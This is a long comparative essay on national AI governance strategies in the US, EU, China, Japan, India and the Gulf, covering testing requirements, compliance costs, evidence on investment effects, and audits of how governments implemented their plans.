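The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her proposal addresses the secrecy of the current system more directly than the fact that testing is voluntary. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help with classified tests, but it could publish the rules and answer to Congress for the results.

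A Senate draft would go furthest, by giving the government power to block a release. This would make testing a full control measure, because a bad result could have a legal consequence. Congress or officials would also have to decide how dangerous a model must be before the government may keep it off the market, a question both of the presidents' orders avoided. If Congress set the threshold too low, it would delay useful models, including those that defenders need to repair their software. If it left the threshold entirely to officials, companies would face much the same uncertainty as Anthropic did in June.

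The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain systems before using them. It mainly addresses discrimination, so it would apply to a biased hiring program, which neither the June order nor the September accord covers.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due about a month after the term ends.

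## Development-first strategies in China, Japan, India and the Gulf

American officials who warn against coming second in AI usually mean second to China. Yet since August 2023 China has required Chinese companies to pass a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public, which no US government has done. Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also have strategies that people often call development-first, but these countries require much less of developers than China does.

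### China's targets for 2030

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets three dates:

| By | Intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
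| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

To meet the minimum targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year for a decade.

The State Council also set a safety goal for China to have its first AI laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English translations can make Chinese policies look narrower than they are. Officials were to develop systematic test methods and a shared test platform, supervise AI from design to use, and punish companies that abused data. The US research plan of 2016 described the technical problems more precisely but had no such deadline.

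The plan also presents AI as a way to control people. The State Council expected AI to track "group cognition and psychological changes" and help maintain social stability. Chinese rules often limit AI systems partly to protect the state's control over what people read and say, which makes the rules harder to compare with Western ones.

### How a Chinese chatbot gets approval

China has no single AI law. It has separate binding rules for different kinds of system, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains, and the Cyberspace Administration of China leads on writing and enforcing them, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. The main ones cover:

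- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022).** Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must register them. Users must be able to switch off personal recommendations.
- **Synthetic media (January 2023).** Providers must label deepfakes that could mislead people.
- **Generative AI (August 2023).** Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a registered algorithm.
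- **Labels (September 2025).** AI-generated content needs a visible label and a hidden one in the file.
- **AI companions (2026).** Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors and need parental consent for users under 14. The final version dropped or softened several other duties, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

A technical document of February 2024 sets out the assessment procedure for generative AI. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

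Neither the EU AI Act nor the American NIST framework sets a pass mark like this. The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing everything.

China's safety test for AI models does not measure the most serious dangers. The first group of risks it covers is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could avoid all of these and pass, yet still give useful help to someone making a pathogen. The document that sets out the test tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it contains no pass mark for any of these.

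The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without an assessment. They do not obviously cover a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download, although foreign users could remove its safeguards.

Approval can take time. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after China's generative AI rules took effect. Baidu was probably waiting in part for the rules to be finished, and it could use the time to improve the product. Still, a government that cared only about speed would have let the company launch in the spring.

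The maximum fine under the recommendation rules is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large company, so the power to suspend a service matters much more. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stronger enforcement in 2026, mainly of the labelling rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, among the apps the regulator sanctioned.

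China's recommendation rules and its 2021 data protection law also forbid shops from using personal data to charge some customers unreasonably more than others, a harm that the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover. The biased hiring program from earlier sections would not need the chatbot assessment, because it generates no content for the public. However, the data protection law requires employers to assess the impact of automated decisions beforehand, and it lets applicants demand an explanation of any such decision that seriously affects them.

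### China's plans of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The national plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, continues this push and promises "extraordinary measures" to support leadership in AI and other technologies (MIT FutureTech, *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*, 2026). The head of the planning ministry cited a projection that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as the 2017 target.

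The five-year plan also has more on safety than its predecessor. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reports that the plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout a system's life. The only specific risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The industry minister told reporters in March that AI must "remain under the control of people", but the plan gives developers no test for this.

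Guidance from Chinese standards bodies is more specific. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes more than 30 measures for developers, operators and users in the framework's second edition, published in 2025. One is a way to return to an earlier version of a model if a new one does not behave as intended. The third edition, from September 2026, covers AI agents and open models, according to Mills. That month, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that the regulator had cited the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

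Developers must label videos, but the framework is voluntary, so they can ignore its advice on loss of control. This may change. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), officials were preparing legislation in November, along with standards to cover AI safety from development to deployment, but had given no timetable.

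A general AI law could take longer. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes that the State Council said in 2023 that it would work towards one, and in March 2026 the legislature was still promising to research the subject. China has moved faster on standards, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because its standards were late. China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but this total covers the whole industry and does not show how many concern safety.

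### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. According to the OECD, the government was worried that Japan was developing and using AI slowly and that the public was concerned about the risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the act an "innovation-first" blueprint.

The full text is in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Four of its articles do most of the work on safety:

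- Article 3 names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible harms, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI.
- Article 7 tells companies to try to use AI actively, and says they "must cooperate" with government measures.
- Article 13 has the government write guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 has the government study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice or "take other necessary measures".

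The act has no penalties, and even the government's power to name companies that misbehave rests on the general wording of Article 16. If the maker of the hiring program ignored official advice to test it for bias, the government could name the company publicly but could not fine it under this act. Japan's older law on equal opportunity already bans sex discrimination in recruitment, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination before making a complaint.

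Publicity can be a strong incentive for a well-known Japanese company that sells to the public or the state, but a much weaker one for a small foreign developer with no reputation in Japan to protect.

Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024. The institute publishes guides to testing and works with its foreign counterparts, but developers are not required to give it their models. The act's most useful safety provision may be Article 16, which provides for the study of actual cases, because those studies could give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules. The act also requires the government to review it in light of international trends and social change, but sets no date for the review.

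### India's change of mind

India's technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The committee that drafted them adopted seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should come before caution if all else is equal. The committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage.

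The committee took risk more seriously than the slogan suggests. It sorted risks into six groups: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. For loss of control, it wanted people to review important decisions before they cause harm. Because nobody can review share trades made in milliseconds, it suggested automatic circuit breakers for trading programs, which is more practical than a general demand for human oversight.

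It also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Organizations could report their own accidents confidentially and without fear of penalties, as pilots do in many countries. A hospital whose scan-reading program missed tumours could then warn others before they made the same mistake. But if reporting is voluntary, the most careless organizations may not report their accidents.

Most of the other measures are voluntary too. The committee recommended graded liability, under which a company's responsibility would depend on its role, the risk and the care it took. It hoped to encourage companies to adopt safeguards through certificates, public recognition and access to regulatory test schemes. It also allowed for making some voluntary measures binding as the industry matured.

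Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that India's 2025 AI guidelines leave people without protection from the state. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidized rice because a state government's computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. No law required an official to check the decision. The same failure could happen under the guidelines, since government offices face no penalty for ignoring them.

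India has twice tried firmer measures. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after industry objected. In February 2026 it required labels on deepfakes, which Pattanaik calls India's first binding rules specific to AI. The ministry made these rules without a vote in parliament and could reverse them the same way, much as a US president can revoke an executive order.

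The government then changed its position on a general law within a year. In December 2025 it told parliament that no such law was necessary yet. On 23 October 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks now justified one, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He had promised a consultation paper by early November. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

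India's capacity for testing is also in doubt. The ministry says it has set up an AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems, and Pattanaik thinks this has given the government useful technical skill. But the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued in October that the country still needed one. By contrast, the ministry can quantify its support for development, which by August 2025 included offering researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidized prices.

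### The Gulf states

The UAE announced its AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed a minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, the same month. A fuller version, which runs to 2031, has eight objectives. Seven concern the country's reputation, priority industries, start-ups, public services, talent, research and data, and the eighth is strong governance and effective regulation. The strategy creates no duty to test a system and no penalty for releasing a dangerous one.

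In 2024 the government added a charter, also non-binding, of 12 principles that include safety and human oversight. Firmer rules exist only in particular places or sectors. For example, since 2023 Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own civil laws, has required companies to tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data. Dubai also licenses self-driving vehicles and can fine their operators.

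The UAE can also control AI through its close ties to the main developers. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that makes the Falcon models, and the country's national security adviser chairs G42, the largest AI company. Both the institute and G42 signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. Officials could probably stop a G42 model with a phone call, which would be faster than any procedure in the EU AI Act, but outsiders cannot know what would prompt them to do so or whether anyone has tested the model.

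The US government sets some of the strictest conditions on Gulf companies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, buy advanced American chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. These are AI security measures that protect the chips from diversion to other countries, and they do little to prevent accidents with the models. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims to make it one of the top 15 countries in AI, and its ethics principles are voluntary.

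### The strategies compared

The table covers what each government asks of the companies that develop AI. It leaves out general laws, such as those on discrimination, and rules for governments' own systems.

| Strategy | Main aim | Risks named | Testing before release | Binding duties | Penalties | Safety institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 | Leadership in research | Design faults, attacks, misaligned goals | Recommended | None | None | None |
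| US, 2023 | Safe AI and US leadership | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading control, bias | Developers report their results | Reports on the largest models | $10,000 or a year in prison | Testing centre |
| US, 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | Cyberattacks, weapons | Voluntary | No federal duty | None | Testing centre, with a narrower task |
| US, 2026 | Staying first | Mainly cyberattacks | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | No federal duty; safety plans in California | Up to $1 million in California | NSA and a smaller testing centre |
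| EU | Trustworthy and competitive AI | Harm to health, safety and rights; four large-scale risks | Required for the most capable models now, and for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | AI Office |
| Britain | Growth | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Voluntary, by the government | None | None | UK institute |
| China | World leadership by 2030 | Banned content, data abuse, deepfakes; loss of control in guidance | Required for most public chatbots | Yes | Small fines, suspension | A network of existing bodies |
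| Japan | Development and use of AI | Crime, data leaks, copyright | Not required | Cooperation with the government | None | Institute without legal powers |

The aims listed in the table are a poor guide to its other columns. Every government in the table wants to lead or grow, and China's goal for 2030 is as ambitious as the American goal of 2025. Both strategies put development first, yet China requires an assessment before a chatbot reaches the public, while the United States in 2025 imposed no federal requirements on the developer.

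Countries with equally light legal duties also differ in how much testing their governments do. Neither Britain nor Japan can fine a developer for refusing a safety test, but Britain has a large team that tests unreleased models, so its government knows far more than Japan's about what these models can do. A label for a country's approach should therefore reflect both its spending and its legal duties, such as the Chinese assessments.

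China's controls are strictest where AI might spread content that the Communist Party forbids. In 2026, Chinese developers, like their American rivals, had mainly voluntary guidance on models that could help with biological weapons or evade human control. The EU is the only government in the table with binding duties on both everyday uses and large-scale risks, and it has postponed most of the duties on everyday uses.

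Comparing governments by which harms they will delay a product to prevent is therefore more informative. China delayed chatbots for content checks. The United States suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because they might help hackers. Japan's act gives its government no power to delay a product, so Japan fits the development-first label best among the governments in the table.

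## The case for putting development first, and the evidence

The argument for putting development first has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain economic and military power over the others.
2. Safety duties slow developers down or drive them abroad.
3. Governments can deal with harm later, or under laws they already have.
4. Development should therefore come first, with safety duties only where they cost little speed.

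Governments seldom state all four steps, but most development-first documents rely on them. The second step is the easiest to check against data, although the data are limited.

### Leadership and power

During the eight months that the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, ran a commission on US leadership in AI, leading companies released about eighteen frontier models by its count, and the United States used AI in at least two military operations, in Venezuela and Iran. When progress is this fast, a lead of a few months could be valuable. The first country with a model that can break into well-defended networks can repair its own systems and attack a rival's before the rival can do the same. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* similarly argues that Britain and its allies should lead, so that autocracies such as China do not gain a significant advantage.

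The economic half of the claim is weaker, because a country can build the best models yet make little use of them. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, put AI adoption in the United States at 28.3%, the 24th highest in the world. Adoption was 61% in Singapore and 54% in the UAE, neither of which builds the leading models. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model slightly behind the best is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, though not for some military tasks.

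Leads in AI are also short, since Chinese open models trail the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by only a few months. This weakens the case for putting development first, because such a short lead cannot decide much by itself. But it also supports that case, because a safety duty that delays development by several months could erase the lead.

The first step gives most countries little guidance because they will not lead in AI whatever they do. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge argues that talk of an arms race harms these countries by making their interest in AI look like a choice between the United States and China. In any case, their governments mostly argue for AI development on the grounds of economic growth. Faveri and Bhasin found national security among the goals of only 15 of the 74 strategies they coded, although some countries probably cover it in separate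 defence plans.

### What compliance costs

In 2025 more than thirty founders and investors warned in an open letter that the EU AI Act could "discourage investment, and ultimately leave Europe behind", according to the start-up platform Vestbee. Mario Draghi had made a similar complaint the year before. The reasoning is plausible, since paperwork that is minor for a large company can take up much of a small company's time, and engineers and investors can move elsewhere. But the signatories stood to gain from lighter rules, so their letter is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

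The European Commission published its own estimate of compliance costs with the draft Act in 2021. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the development cost. The organization using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

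These figures leave out the quality management system the Act also requires. The consultants who assessed the draft's costs for the Commission estimated that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with a single €170,000 product would spend more on the quality system than on the product. A company with twenty such products would pay at most €16,500 per product to set the system up, and a maker of medical devices would already have one under older law. The burden therefore varies much more between companies than the Commission's average suggests.

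In July 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated a far higher total cost for the Act of €31 billion over five years. He also expected it to reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that he had applied their numbers too broadly. Their highest overhead estimate, 17%, applied only to high-risk systems, and only if a company followed none of the required practices already.

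Much of the dispute is about how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. In *EU AI Act*, the lawyer Whittaker reports a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU that suggested 33% or more. If the true share is 33% rather than 10%, the total cost more than triples. However, the start-ups were judging their own products against a draft of the law, and the final version exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk.

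All of these numbers are forecasts. Most of the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so nobody has yet measured what they cost.

### The investment gap

The United States invests far more in AI than Europe does. Critics of the Act often cite this gap, which existed before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Private investment in North America was already several times Europe's in 2016. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the EU had trailed the United States and China in private AI investment since 2015, and that the gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

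The supply of capital is a likelier cause. According to *GDPR and Home Bias*, venture capital funds based in the EU have raised about $794 billion less than American ones since 2013. The United States has had 137 funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. This gap matters more for AI than for most industries because AI now attracts nearly half of global venture capital (European Commission, *Funding the AI Economy*, 2025). A company that needs several hundred million dollars to train a model can turn to few European funds.

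The gap predates the Act, so the Act did not create it. Determining whether the Act has widened the gap since 2021 would require knowing how much Europeans would have invested without the Act.

The same difficulty arises with start-up numbers. After April 2021, the number of new AI companies in the EU fell relative to the United States. Attributing this fall to the Act requires assuming that the two regions would otherwise have moved in parallel. That is hard to believe, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up European energy prices during this period and ChatGPT set off an investment boom centred on California.

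*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) uses six years of data to compare device approvals, patent filings and venture funding in healthcare AI before and after the Commission announced the Act. It finds no sustained, statistically significant change, except that one data set, from the OECD, showed a difference in averages between EU and other countries. The result gives some support to defenders of the Act, but an effect is least likely to appear in healthcare, because device makers already face strict rules and the Act's own duties for their products are still more than a year and a half away.

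### What another EU law did to investors

The best attempt to isolate the effect of an EU digital law concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that American investors' deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to about 50 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals at home increased. On its own, this pattern could simply reflect a boom in the United States.

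The full paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, therefore combines three comparisons: before and after the GDPR, Europe and the United States, and industries that depend heavily on personal data and those that do not. For example, if deals fell by 25% in data-heavy European industries and by 10% in other European industries, while the two groups moved together in the United States, the 15-point difference would be hard to attribute to a general European slump or an American boom. The researchers found a relative decline of 19.2% in financing rounds with American investors and no European ones.

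This is good evidence that an EU digital law can deter foreign investors, but weaker evidence that total investment fell, because some American investors may have invested alongside a European partner instead. The GDPR also applies to almost every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's strict duties cover a minority of AI systems.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) judged the evidence on whether the GDPR stifled innovation "weak, inconclusive". Interviews with German start-ups produced no clear result, while other studies found that the law favoured large companies. The paper predicted that the AI Act would make the EU market harder to enter, which might also make profits safer for the companies that succeeded there. It also predicted that research would probably leave the EU if the Act regulated research itself. The final Act mostly exempts research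 and testing before a model goes on sale, which removes some of the reason to move research elsewhere.

The second step is partly right. Safety duties cost money, and the burden is heaviest for small companies without a quality system. But no study has shown whether the AI Act reduced investment in European AI.

### Leaving harm for later

Nabil (2025) argues for the third step in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*. Writing to the White House for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, he says the danger of AI depends on its use. For example, he considers software that optimizes a nuclear plant's operations much riskier than software that looks for scratches there. He also doubts that lawmakers could list the dangerous uses in advance, since few people could have predicted the spread of chatbots five years earlier. He prefers Britain's reliance on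 existing regulators. Fenkell, in a post for the AI company Scale, similarly wants the government to modernize existing law rather than replace it.

Nabil was right about prediction, as the EU found when ChatGPT was released halfway through negotiations on the AI Act. His nuclear example is less fair to the Act, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure but would not regulate the scratch detector.

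Existing law also helps only if somebody enforces it. In June 2019 the EU's expert group recommended a coordinated strategy for applying existing laws to AI, and the Commission repeated this in its 2021 plan. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission never carried it out, though there was narrower work, such as a joint investigation of ChatGPT by consumer authorities. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2021 that its ban on unfair practices covered racially biased algorithms. In *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues considered this an exception among federal agencies.

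Waiting to regulate is reasonable when a court or regulator can remedy the harm afterwards. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects can at least receive compensation. But nobody can recall a downloadable model after it turns out to help people make pathogens, so a rule to prevent that harm only works if it is in place before the model's release.

Nabil argued for light regulation rather than none. He warned that treating every AI rule as harmful could increase misuse and leave companies with a patchwork of state laws, and he wanted Congress to write general principles into law. His argument gives little support to a government that removes duties without replacing them.

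### Can safety speed up adoption?

Many supporters of safety duties see no need to choose between speed and safety. They argue that people adopt what they trust, a point the White House partly accepted in its Action Plan. On this view, a hospital will buy a scan-reading program sooner if it can see an independent test of it, and developers will know what to build if the rules are clear.

The argument that rules encourage adoption by increasing trust makes sense, but the evidence for it is poor. Singapore and the UAE are far ahead of the United States in using AI, and both rely mainly on voluntary frameworks, so rapid adoption evidently does not require strict duties. In the EU, where 8% of businesses used AI in 2021, the European Court of Auditors attributed small companies' low use to a lack of money and expertise, so distrust is not always what holds buyers back.

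The argument from accidents is better supported. Roberts and colleagues point to aviation, where weak oversight of the manufacturer preceded the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. The crashes killed 346 people, and American regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months. Counting lost time alone, a one-month test is worth it if it lowers the chance of a 20-month grounding by more than five percentage points. By the same measure, it is not worth it just to avoid an interruption shorter than a month. Anthropic's two suspended models, for example, were unavailable for at most 18 days in June 2026.

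Such calculations leave out the people who get hurt, and protecting them is the main reason for safety rules. A company that counts only its own delays will test too little whenever most of the harm falls on others.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth follows only for duties that take a lot of time. The American reporting duty of 2023 required only paperwork from very large developers, so abolishing it can have saved them very little time. A duty to wait for a regulator's approval could cause months of delay, especially if the regulator is short of staff. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that capable officials will help decide which countries succeed in AI. If he is right, a government that wants both speed and safety should hire more testers before it abolishes the tests.

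### What the strategy texts have in common

If governments had to choose between development and safety, their strategies should fall into clear camps. Commentators usually describe an American camp that favours innovation, a European camp that favours regulation, and a Chinese camp led by the state.

Roberts and colleagues compared the main EU and US policy documents from 2016 to 2021, asking what kind of society each government wanted AI to serve and how much progress it had made towards that. They thought the EU's vision was more coherent and ethically preferable, with aims rooted in individual rights. The US government discouraged new regulation at home but intervened abroad, restricting exports and pressing other countries to open their markets.

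They found mixed progress on both sides. The EU was drafting a law, but it had less funding than its rivals, and its members were unequally prepared, with Finland ranking 55 places above Croatia on an index of AI readiness. American efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy consisted mostly of high-level principles. The authors say their verdict rests on their own ethical views, and someone who cares more about growth could read the same documents and prefer the American approach. Their criticism that the EU gave little thought to systemic risk is also out of date, because the final AI Act devotes a set of duties to it.

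Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, tested all three camps in 2026. They took the latest flagship strategy of 56 countries from x.Machina, a policy database they founded, and scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores reflect what a text is about, so two strategies can come out close without sharing vocabulary. From them the authors built two measures. One weighs ethics and regulation against growth and innovation. The other records how much a text stresses practical delivery. The countries fell into four clusters:

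| Cluster | What the texts stress | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | Ethics and rules alongside other aims | Canada, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | Practical delivery | Brazil, Britain, Denmark, Italy, United States |
| Balanced (economic and public) | The economy and public services | China, Estonia, India, Japan, Singapore |
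| Low-salience | None of the eight themes strongly | Cyprus, Finland, UAE |

None of the three supposed models has its own cluster. EU members appear in all four clusters, and China's strategy reads most like those of India, Japan and several small democracies.

The result depends on the choice of document. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan to place the United States on the map, and they note that the White House's March 2026 recommendations would have placed it elsewhere.

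Other researchers have analysed the strategies differently. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated each country high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management. Faveri and Bhasin recorded only whether a theme was present, so one sentence on ethics counted as much as a chapter. The Stimson Center came closer to measuring commitment. It assessed 54 strategies for "policy depth", which includes the institutions and money behind each aim, and found the EU deepest on data governance and ethics.

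The clusters are a poor guide to companies' legal duties. Denmark and Italy are in a different cluster from France and Germany, but the AI Act binds companies in all four countries equally. An EU country's national strategy may cover regulation only briefly because the EU has already regulated AI. Japan and China share a cluster, but of the two, only China requires most public chatbots to pass an assessment.

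### Did governments do what they wrote?

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) was the first systematic check on whether the US government had carried out its AI strategy. It covered Donald Trump's two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers broke these into 45 requirements, looked for public evidence that officials had met each one, and could verify fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies they checked, including some that plainly used machine learning, had not published an inventory of their AI uses.

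Compliance had improved a great deal by October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of the main federal agencies had filed what the Biden White House required, either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 12% of the agencies covered by Trump's 2019 order had published the plans it called for. The two groups of agencies are not identical, but that does not explain so large a difference.

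The content of the plans was less impressive. Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 25 were writing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. About 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for money for AI. Excluding the Defense Department, those that had asked requested an average of $270,000 for the office of their chief AI officer, roughly enough for one or two staff. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already had another senior job.

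The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI plans of 2018 and 2021. The EU beat its investment target of €20 billion for 2018 to 2020, though the Commission had never documented why it chose that figure. The EU's spending on AI research later fell €600 million short because a new funding programme started late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had multi-year spending targets.

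The auditors' findings on trustworthy AI were worse. The Commission's ethics guidelines were not binding, even on the Commission itself when it awarded EU funding, and nobody checked whether people applied them consistently across the EU. The auditors concluded that there was no assurance that the 2018 plan had promoted trustworthy AI. The Council of the EU agreed that AI projects needed measurable targets.

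The newest count covers Trump's Action Plan. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) sorted its 103 recommendations by what the public record showed on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly carried out | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Testing was among the more active areas. The US testing centre had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 with the UK institute. There was no record that any agency had used the results. Progress on biosecurity was poor. The Wilson Center found no public sign of the promised enforcement of DNA screening, and the older system of suppliers' assurances was still in place.

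The development measures were also slow to produce results. The Wilson Center found that agencies had chosen sites for data centres and sped up permit procedures, but it found no completed data centre or new power supply that it could credit to the plan. Agencies did best on tasks they could finish by publishing a document, whatever its subject. Slow delivery is therefore poor evidence that a government was insincere about safety in particular.

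### Aims, money and enforcement

Nobody appears to have tested across countries whether governments that write more about safety also spend more on it, and the data to do so hardly exist. The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission start labelling AI research in its own budget. Unless a government can identify its AI spending, it cannot work out how much of it went to safety.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Britain's 2021 strategy mentioned long-term risk only briefly, but the country later built a large testing team. The US research plan of 2016 described safety problems in detail but set aside no specific sum for them.

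A deadline and a named official seem to matter more than the wording of an aim. The American compliance plans had both, and most agencies filed them. The rise from 12% to 86% does not prove that these features caused it, because ChatGPT had also made AI a priority for every agency head in the meantime. The figures also measure only whether agencies filed a plan. Someone would have to check directly whether an agency then tested a system, or stopped using one that failed, and the Stanford researchers had only public documents.
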